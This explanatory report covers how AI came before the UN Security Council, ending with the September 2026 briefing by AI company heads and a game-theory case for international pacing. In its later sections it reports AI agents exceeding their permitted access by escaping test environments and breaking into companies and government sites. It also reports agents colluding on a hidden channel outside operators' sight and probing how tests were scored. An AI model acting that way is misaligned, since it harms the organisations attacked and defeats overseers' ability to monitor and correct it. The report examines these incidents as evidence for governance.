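# AI at the United Nations: what leaders have said and the case for international coordination

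## How artificial intelligence came before the United Nations

The United Nations Security Council, the UN's body for peace and security, held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023. It met on the subject again in December 2024 and September 2025, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it on 23 September 2026. During the same years, the General Assembly, in which every member state sits, adopted its first resolutions on AI and agreed to create a scientific panel and an annual forum. Governments and AI companies disagree about whether advanced AI poses dangers that no company or country can manage alone. Those who think it does also disagree about what states should promise one another.

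### Who can decide what

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, gives the Security Council powers that no other UN body has. The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. All 193 UN member states must carry out the Council's binding decisions, such as arms embargoes or economic sanctions, and the Council can authorise military force. These decisions need nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against. The Council therefore cannot impose rules on AI against the wishes of the United States or China, where most of the companies that build the strongest models are based.

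Most Council meetings produce either no outcome or one much weaker than a binding decision. Members may simply hear briefings, or they may agree on a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all 15 but lacks the force of a resolution. One or more members can also host informal Arria-formula meetings, which cannot produce decisions. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and that member can choose topics for meetings of its own. AI reached the Council this way when Britain, the United States and South Korea each put it on the programme during their presidencies.

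Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. But the Assembly's resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, meaning that no state objects strongly enough to demand a vote. It also controls the UN's budget and can set up new bodies.

The Secretary-General, who was António Guterres throughout these meetings, runs the UN's staff and can draw the Security Council's attention to threats to peace. He can also appoint advisers, bring people together and make proposals. He cannot make law, so each of his proposals on AI has depended on states to act on it.

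### What the speakers were worried about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. In July 2023 these included OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned to the Security Council. The 2023 versions of those systems would no longer count as frontier AI.

Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. At that first meeting, Clark's example was an AI system that helps people understand biology but may also help someone create a biological weapon (verbatim record, UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023).

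Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that humankind must keep the ability to press the pause button at critical moments. After a loss of control, the system would keep running even if someone pressed the button, for example because it had already copied itself to computers that its operators did not know about.

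Concentration of power means that a few companies, people or states control the most capable AI and what it makes possible. Clark suggested thinking of AI as human labour that trades at the speed of a computer and gets cheaper and better over time. If only one company could sell the work of tireless artificial experts, every employer and ministry that came to rely on them would have to accept that company's terms.

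Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, presented these three dangers together when he briefed the Council in 2025. He took them from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that he chairs and more than 100 independent experts work on. He added that many futures are possible, including very good ones, and that states should plan for the worst outcomes even if they are unlikely.

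### July 2023: the first meeting

Parts of the UN had worked on AI for years before the Council took it up. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons dates from 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2021 China hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced recommendations on the ethics of AI. After generative AI arrived, Guterres reminded the Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and said he was both shocked and impressed.

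Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. The outside speakers were Clark and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A preview of the meeting, Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as the likely speakers. It correctly predicted that the meeting would produce no outcome.

Guterres made the most ambitious request of the day, welcoming calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He offered three existing bodies as models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses research. He did not choose among them, but he wanted the new entity to "establish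 and administer" agreed monitoring and governance mechanisms, which goes well beyond assessing research.

He also explained why the job would be hard. Powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world leaving very little trace. This last difference complicates the comparison with the atomic agency, whose inspectors have physical material to count.

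Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control, and to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

Clark made the smaller, more technical request that governments learn how to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, misuse and safety flaws. He said no standards or even best practices existed at the time for testing frontier systems, so companies knew far more about their products than the governments that might regulate them. He argued that any sensible regulation would start with the ability to measure a given capability or flaw, and that grand policy ideas would fail without it.

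People tend to remember a line from Clark's briefing that he may not have spoken. In *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, Edith Lederer reported for the Associated Press that, according to Clark, the big technology companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems. Those words do not appear in the official record of his briefing. He said that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors", that governments must build up their own expertise, and that outsiders needed a way to check the companies' work. The paraphrase is a fair reading of what his argument implies, but it is harsher than the speech.

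Zeng asked the Council to set up a working group on AI for peace and security, which it could have done by itself. Experts in the group would look at near-term and long-term problems and advise the members. He thought that scientists would reach consensus more easily than diplomats would. In the bleakest assessment of the day, he also said that both present and future AI carry a risk of human extinction, because humans have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses.

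Several states doubted that the Security Council was the right venue. Brazil's representative, who opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security problem and said the General Assembly, with its universal membership, was a better place for a long-term discussion. Switzerland, however, thought the Council had a duty to monitor the threat. Mozambique was one of the few to say that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it poses an existential risk.

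### 2024: the General Assembly agrees on texts

The Assembly produced most of what the UN agreed on over the following year, largely as Brazil had wanted. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, which the United States had introduced. The resolution promotes safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems that respect human rights and serve economic and social progress. In mid-2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on international cooperation in capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and access that AI requires.

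The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, confirmed this to the Council that December (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024), as did Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Within a few months, the two leading AI powers had each let the other's resolution pass. This shows only limited agreement, because neither resolution obliges a government to do anything and both concern aims that are hard to oppose in public, but it is more than the Council achieved.

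Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York. It is an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1). In the Compact, they decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025. Member states also requested options for financing AI capacity in countries that lack it. Guterres called the Compact the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance.

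Guterres proposed a new UN entity in July 2023 and appointed an advisory body to work out the options. That body's blueprint informed the Compact, and states then accepted a panel to assess evidence and a forum for discussion. Neither is tasked with administering monitoring mechanisms, which was the strongest part of his original proposal.

The Council adopted one text that year, a presidential statement on science and technology in general that Switzerland had drafted. The United Nations (2024) reported that the Council adopted it unanimously on 21 October 2024. Members acknowledged that the breakthroughs they expected this decade could help or harm international peace, and promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. Security Council Report's list of Council documents on AI up to August 2025 contains only this statement and the records of two meetings.

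### December 2024: open models and public money

Blinken presided when the Council returned to AI on 19 December 2024. The two outside speakers were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Neither asked for the kind of oversight that had dominated the first meeting.

LeCun wanted governments to cooperate on building AI. He asked them to gather cultural material in all the world's languages, provide supercomputers in several regions, and find a way to train one free and open model across all of them. An open model is one that anyone can download and adapt. He also asked countries to align their regulations so that no national rule would hinder the release of open models. He argued that all of people's information would soon pass through AI systems, and that many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies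 to control it.

LeCun saw no evidence that the AI of the day posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks, and he said that it could not really reason or plan. He was judging the systems of 2024, so his assessment is of little use for judging later models. He expected machines to surpass human intellectual abilities at some point, but was confident that they would stay under human control because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape ours.

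LeCun and Clark both had a stake in the expert advice they gave the Council, though that does not make either man wrong. Meta, LeCun's employer, had built its AI strategy on open models, which developers had downloaded 650 million times by his count, and rules that protected such models would have suited the company. Clark had asked for safety tests, and his company had made safety its selling point.

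Li was concerned that a few very large corporations and a few nations did most of the innovating. She said governments should fund research, education and computing power, as the United States had begun to do with a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers and government data. She also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of centres that would pool money and experts across countries and set norms for responsible development.

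Blinken went further than either of his guests, telling the Council that it should use its collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Russia objected to this direction and warned against rules led by the West. *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, a United Nations press summary, included that warning in its headline. The meeting produced no agreed text. Five days later the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, which affirms that international law applies to the use of AI in war.

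### September 2025: a warning and a refusal

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. Bengio, who spoke by video, said that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, he also told the members that scientists still do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions and never harm people. This contradicted the confidence LeCun had expressed in the same chamber nine months earlier. The disagreement matters because the case for international rules on loss of control is much weaker if reliable guardrails are an engineering task that companies will complete anyway.

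Bengio therefore wanted far more research on safe AI, and governments with real insight into what companies are building. He also supported international "red lines", limits that no developer may cross. He and some 200 others, among them former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had called for these that week. He raised a problem that the earlier outside speakers had not, which is that countries may not trust each other, so an agreement between them needs ways to check that each side is keeping it. Engineers still have to develop much of the software and hardware for this.

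The views of Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, were closer to Li's. Choi wanted AI that needs less data and computing power, so that researchers outside a few rich companies could build it, and AI that works properly in languages other than English. To achieve this, she asked governments to fund risky science that the market neglects, share data sets and computers with countries that have none, and train people across borders.

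The American position had changed completely by then. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes the Trump administration's representative rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, pointed out the contrast with what the United States had promoted when it hosted the previous meeting. China called for consensus on global governance. Russia still argued that the Council would only duplicate work being done elsewhere. Slovenia suggested that members at least receive regular briefings on AI.

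The UN's account of the debate mentions no resolution or statement at the end. After three formal meetings, the Council had not created Zeng's working group, adopted a standard for the tests that Clark wanted, or endorsed any of Bengio's red lines. But on 2 September 2026 its members held an informal interactive dialogue on AI, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes as the latest in a series of debates and warnings. Three weeks later, the heads of three AI companies took the floor.

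## What AI leaders told the Security Council in September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting on AI for the 23rd, while presidents and foreign ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired it. The agenda item was the usual "maintenance of international peace and security", but the subject was narrower than before. According to *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report from elbalad.news, the Council focused for the first time on the safety of increasingly capable systems and the chance that people lose control of them.

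In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, an anonymous European diplomat explained to Reuters before the meeting why the subject belonged in the Council. The key question, the diplomat said, was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. That would answer Brazil's 2023 objection that a mostly civilian technology is a matter for the General Assembly. But the outside speakers had other dangers in mind, and neither Yoshua Bengio's published speech nor the most detailed account of Sam Altman's mentions a war started by software.

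Four AI leaders spoke. Bengio came this time as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Chefs vor dem UN-Sicherheitsrat* reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, attended in person, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared by video. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, an American company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. He spoke over a faulty remote connection, according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

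The heads of three American companies told the Council about the danger of a few companies controlling AI, but no Chinese company briefed it. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known developers, is among the four briefers that elbalad.news lists. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, names no Chinese firm either.

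Barrot compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the companies were right to tell governments that preventing disaster could not be left to industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected new global governance structures, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation.

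### Four accounts of the promise and the danger

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* began with incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, for example by running programs and visiting websites. Bengio said that in recent months, agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating; a person who did the same would have committed crimes.

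He then named the same three dangers as a year earlier: misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He spent little time on benefits, but he said he was confident that people can create AI that demonstrably stays under human control. He said he is working on this himself.

Bengio's line that "the dangers are real and imminent" was widely quoted from his speech. It appears in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, and in elbalad.news. Neither includes his next sentence, which says that the future remains uncertain and debated, although the severity of the risks is extraordinary. Together, the two sentences make the more careful claim that dangerous behaviour is already here but nobody knows how far it will go.

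Amodei asked the Council's members to put aside their differences and confront a "global opportunity and global threat" that had arrived at the same time. His example of the opportunity was a molecular machine that Anthropic had just announced, which he said might become a new way of editing genes. He warned that AI could help bioterrorists make biological weapons, and that the capabilities of models could accelerate until developers can no longer control them. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling the management of these risks the most important global security issue today.

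News reports differ on how he weighed the two dangers. Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that he treated biological weapons as the greatest, while Yeni Şafak and Xinhua listed both without ranking them. His most quoted remark was that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", which makes it a warning about what governments and companies might fail to do. He then said Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

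Altman spoke more about what AI is for. He said it could be like a new renaissance of creativity and discovery, or like a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray. In the better version, people gain more agency to learn, build and take part in the world. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) quotes him saying that there are many things AI "cannot and should not automate".

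IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a long Chinese summary of Altman's speech, describes two ways he thought things could go badly wrong. First, people could lose control of the future because AI advances too fast for them to keep up or to intervene when they need to. Second, the strongest models, and the power that comes with them, could end up in few hands, allowing one person, company or country to impose its worldview on everyone else. Altman said that OpenAI must reject this second outcome even where it would benefit from it.

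The Associated Press reported the first of these, that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Altman's "assessment". In the longer account, it is one of two failures he wanted the world to avoid, and he did not give his own estimate of its probability. He said that a chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 1% or 0.1%. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised this as meaning that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

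No developer could show that it had met this standard as a number, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model that does not yet exist carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Altman's working rule was that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it (get it to pursue the aims its developers and users intend), monitor it and keep it safe. How well that rule works depends on who judges the evidence, and Bengio wanted independent experts to do it.

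Altman described OpenAI's position as a "middle path". The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that he warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", slang for the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity. Someone can consistently reject that belief and still consider a 0.1% risk too high. But a person who puts the danger at 0.1% and a person who puts it at 10% could both claim to be on the middle path, and they would probably want quite different laws.

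Delangue disagreed with the others about the biggest risk, which he sees as unequal access to powerful AI. Attackers may have tools that defenders lack, and a handful of companies or countries may have what nobody else does. He also warned against narratives based on fear. According to Xinhua, he argued that talking about AI as if it were a person and borrowing images from science fiction can frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Barrot had used an image from science fiction while chairing the meeting.

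### Where they agreed and where they did not

All four wanted countries to work together on AI, and all four objected to a small group controlling it. That objection was a concession from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies are part of the small group, but it required little of them in the short run because neither offered to hand anything over. Altman said that anyone who believes himself the only trustworthy steward of AI can use that belief "to justify almost anything else". His remark is slightly at odds with Amodei's claim to the best safety record in the industry, although a company can have the best record without being the only one fit to hold the technology.

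The speakers agreed less about loss of control than they appeared to. Bengio pointed to agents that escape their developers' confinement. Amodei worried about a later stage, when models improve faster than developers can make them safe. Altman's concern was broader and included institutions that cannot keep pace and decisions that nobody can understand. A company might fix the problem Bengio described with better containment and closer monitoring, but those measures would not help a parliament that needs three years to pass a law about systems that change every few months.

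The sharpest disagreement is between Delangue and Amodei, though neither is reported to have addressed the other. If the danger lies in what a model can do, wider access increases it and restricting access makes sense. But if the danger is that a few people have a capability others lack, restriction causes the harm. Which of them is right may depend on the subject. In computer security, a tool that finds a flaw in a program also helps the program's owner repair it, so wide access can help defenders at least as much as attackers. With a recipe for a virus, however, defenders would need vaccines, which take months to make even when the design is quick. Someone could therefore accept both Delangue's argument about cyberattacks and Amodei's about biological weapons, but would then need a different rule on access for each.

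Each of the company heads stood to gain from what he told the Council, as Clark and LeCun had at the earlier meetings. Hugging Face distributes models that anyone can download, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they keep to themselves. Süddeutsche Zeitung noted Altman's reputation for telling each audience what it wants to hear. ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week after their heads called for the industry to slow down.

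Bengio acknowledged that many people take the companies' warnings for a marketing stunt. He said he understood the distrust, but that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described. He was more critical of the companies' claim that a race leaves them no choice about how fast they go, though Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI did not consider itself locked in such a race.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

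The best evidence for Bengio's account came from another briefer's company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August.

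On 26 August, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR reported that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

These numbers support the central part of what Bengio told the Council. The agents did escape and coordinate, and the attack hit a real company. Bengio also said the agents had escaped in order to cheat, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That is less blatant, but not much better.

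Words like "cheat" and "hide" are also the sort of language that Delangue warned about, and the incident is alarming enough without them. Software broke into a company's computers without being told to, and it used a channel its operators did not know existed. The operators worked out what had happened a week after the attack was over.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on how long people must be unable to stop a system before the term applies. OpenAI could not direct or correct its agents during those three days because it did not know what they were doing, but it could act once it knew. METR's main findings do not describe any agents that kept running after someone tried to shut them down, which is the situation China's ambassador had in mind in 2023 when he spoke of a pause button. The break-in therefore demonstrated a failure of containment and monitoring. Permanent loss of control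 is still a forecast, but LeCun's confidence in 2024 that guardrails would keep AI in check is harder to share after July.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described another case to reporters while the Council was meeting. He said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public. The Indian Express covered his remarks in its report on the briefing. This time the victim was a government, which makes it harder to argue that such incidents are only a matter for the companies.

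In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three real organisations during incorrectly configured tests. Anthropic may still have the best record in the industry, as Amodei believes, but the Council had only his word for it.

Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He told the members that the attack was less important than the fact that "we defended ourselves with AI". Hugging Face used a Chinese model for this because, he said, it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

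A security team has to take apart hostile code and work out how the intruder got in, so its questions look very much like an attacker's. American developers train their models to refuse many such questions, and a model cannot easily distinguish defenders from attackers. In the July attack, rules meant to stop attackers seem to have hindered a victim, and people who argue for tighter restrictions should take that harm into account. Still, a model that answers defenders freely will answer attackers just as freely, and one successful defence cannot show which side gains more. Delangue also predicted that attacks will increasingly come from systems that companies build privately, and that defenders will mostly use open tools. The July attack fits that pattern, but it is a single case.

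### The evidence on biological weapons

The public evidence is weaker for Amodei's first risk, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody at the meeting is reported to have cited an attack in which this had happened.

Süddeutsche Zeitung mentions the nearest thing to a real case. Anthropic had recently disclosed that a scientist outside the United States had used its AI to study how bird flu jumps to mammals. Following Amodei's reasoning, the newspaper suggests that misuse of that knowledge could lead to the next pandemic. But scientists also study these jumps to prepare for outbreaks. The case shows that people bring dangerous subjects to AI models, but not that this scientist meant harm or that the model supplied something he could not have found elsewhere.

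The technical term for that last question is "uplift", meaning how much more someone can do with an AI model than with a search engine and a library. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign some novices to get help from an AI model and then compare how far the two groups get with real laboratory work. The only such trial used models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced several times by September 2026. It can therefore neither confirm nor refute what Amodei said about current systems.

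The evidence on newer models is mostly the developers' own judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a report on the testing of two of its models. It says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, the more serious of its concerns.

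The trial was about novices, and someone who has never grown cells in a dish may get stuck on handiwork that written advice can't teach. The system card is about well-funded groups with trained staff, who may lack only the knowledge. Anthropic's statement about these groups could still be true even if AI gave novices no useful help. Amodei's warning is therefore most plausible for capable organisations using a model whose safeguards have been removed or evaded, and least plausible for a lone amateur. Outsiders have little evidence about either case, so a government that wanted to check the claim would have to run its own tests or trust a company that has an interest in the answer.

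### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei's second risk, capabilities that accelerate beyond control, depends on AI taking part in the development of AI. Altman also singled out this process, which he called recursive self-improvement. He told the Council that progress could speed up quickly if developers automate more of AI development, and he asked for great caution.

AI companies say they have begun to automate AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the figure is weaker evidence of automation than it looks. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" capable of well-defined tasks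 that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts still needed a person to step in.

An outside test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI seemed to lack the judgement to do research worth publishing. People would have to hand over that judgement to AI before they could lose control of its progress.

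AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. This may lead to the acceleration that Amodei and Altman described, but that is a forecast, and a reasonable person could doubt it. If they are right, though, waiting for proof would leave the least time to act on it.

### The discoveries

The two company heads who warned most about AI also brought evidence of what it can do for people. Amodei cited the molecular machine, which Anthropic announced on the day of the briefing. Reuters reported the news under the headline *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Some cut DNA at a chosen place, and scientists have turned these into tools for changing genes. Amodei told the Council that the new system might be another such tool and that doctors might one day use it in gene therapy.

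A research group in Copenhagen soon questioned how much credit Claude deserved. The group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

The dispute is about who discovered what, not about the enzyme system itself. This matters for Amodei's argument because he offered the discovery as a sign of what AI can contribute. If Claude reached the result mostly by itself, similar discoveries might come quickly in fields where human experts are scarce. If it added a last step to four years of other people's work, it was a useful assistant, and the pace of discovery still depends on the number of scientists it can assist. The Reuters headline's phrase "helped discover" is true in either case. The gene therapy is even further off. Amodei said only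 that the system could potentially serve as an editing mechanism.

Altman used an example from mathematics, according to IT之家. He told the members that three years earlier OpenAI's models could manage only primary-school arithmetic, and that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem a few weeks before the meeting. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. The open question about them is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians consider among the hardest in their field.

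Claims like this have an advantage over forecasts because other people can check them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

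Altman said that solving such mathematical problems would help people find new knowledge, which would improve health care and living standards. His claim about those improvements is a forecast, as is his warning about loss of control. Even with a proof about fluids, the benefits he promised would depend on years of work by engineers, doctors and regulators.

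## Why acting alone is said not to be enough

Amodei told the Security Council that managing the risks of AI is "bigger than any one company", Yeni Şafak reported. The argument behind that remark has four premises:

1. Serious harm from AI crosses borders.
2. Whoever slows down alone loses ground to those who do not.
3. Everyone would be better off if all slowed down under a shared rule.
4. Rivals can agree on such a rule and keep it.

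People who make this argument mostly want pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. A pause would instead stop work on the strongest models for a time.

The argument applies to both companies and countries, and speakers often switch between the two without saying so. The difference matters because a national law can bind every company in a country, while no law binds both the United States and China unless both accept it.

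### Harm that crosses borders

The attack on Hugging Face involved two American companies, but the Australian case crossed national borders, and other cases may have too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, the research group that described it, said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI.

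The same list includes break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Four developers have reported similar accidents, so a company that is careful with its own models can still be harmed by another developer's mistakes.

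In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If this happened, there would be victims in every country with computers.

The first premise is therefore well supported, but it does not by itself show that a treaty is needed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American companies, so a strict American law could have covered every one of these accidents. Australia would have benefited from that law without signing a treaty. Harm that crosses borders gives other countries a reason to care about American rules, but they need a treaty only if the United States will not regulate its companies strictly enough, perhaps because it fears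 falling behind.

### A worked example of the race

This example is the author's, and its numbers are invented. Two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose to pace or to race. If one races while the other paces, the racer gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so the gains and losses cancel out. But each racer also adds a chance q of a disaster in which each side loses 200 points. If q is 2%, each side loses an average of 4 points for every developer that races.

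| One developer's average result | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 10%, but a second racer adds no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival paces | +6 | −10 | −10 |
| It paces, its rival races | −14 | −30 | −30 |
| Both race | −8 | −40 | −20 |

At q = 2%, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing yields +6 instead of 0 if the rival paces, and −8 instead of −14 if the rival races. So both race and end up with −8, although they could both have had 0 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace would not hold on its own, since each side could gain 6 by breaking it. A rule requiring both to pace would need a penalty of more than 6, or more than 12 if inspectors caught only half of the violations.

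At q = 10%, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 0 rather than −10 if the rival paces, and −30 rather than −40 if the rival races. Each side therefore slows down out of self-interest, without a treaty. The threshold is q = 5%, where the extra danger a racer brings on itself exactly offsets the 10 points it hopes to gain.

People who disagree about q will therefore disagree about whether a treaty is needed. Someone who puts q at zero will see no need for one. At 0.1%, both developers race, but each loses only 0.4 points by doing so, which may be too little to justify negotiating. A treaty helps most when the danger is serious but still too small to stop a selfish developer from racing. Altman did not draw this distinction when he told the Council that a 10%, 1% or 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable. If his three figures are read as values of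 q, only 10% would make developers slow down without a treaty.

The two sides may also disagree about q. Suppose the cautious side believes it is 10% and the bold side believes it is 2%. The cautious side paces regardless, and the bold side races and expects to gain 6. The bold side would get 0 under a treaty, so it refuses to sign. The cautious side could threaten to race as well, but by its own estimate this would lower its payoff from −30 to −40, so the threat is hard to believe. Unconditional restraint can therefore remove a rival's reason to negotiate.

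In the last column, a single racer creates the whole risk, which might be true if one runaway system could do all the damage. Pacing is better if the rival paces (0 against −10), but racing is better if the rival races (−20 against −30). With these numbers, each side paces only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. Neither side gains by cheating if the other paces, so an agreement here needs hardly any punishment, but it does need ways for each side to check that the other is really pacing.

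### A published model

At Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

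The last parameter is enmity, e. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team with safety level s cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

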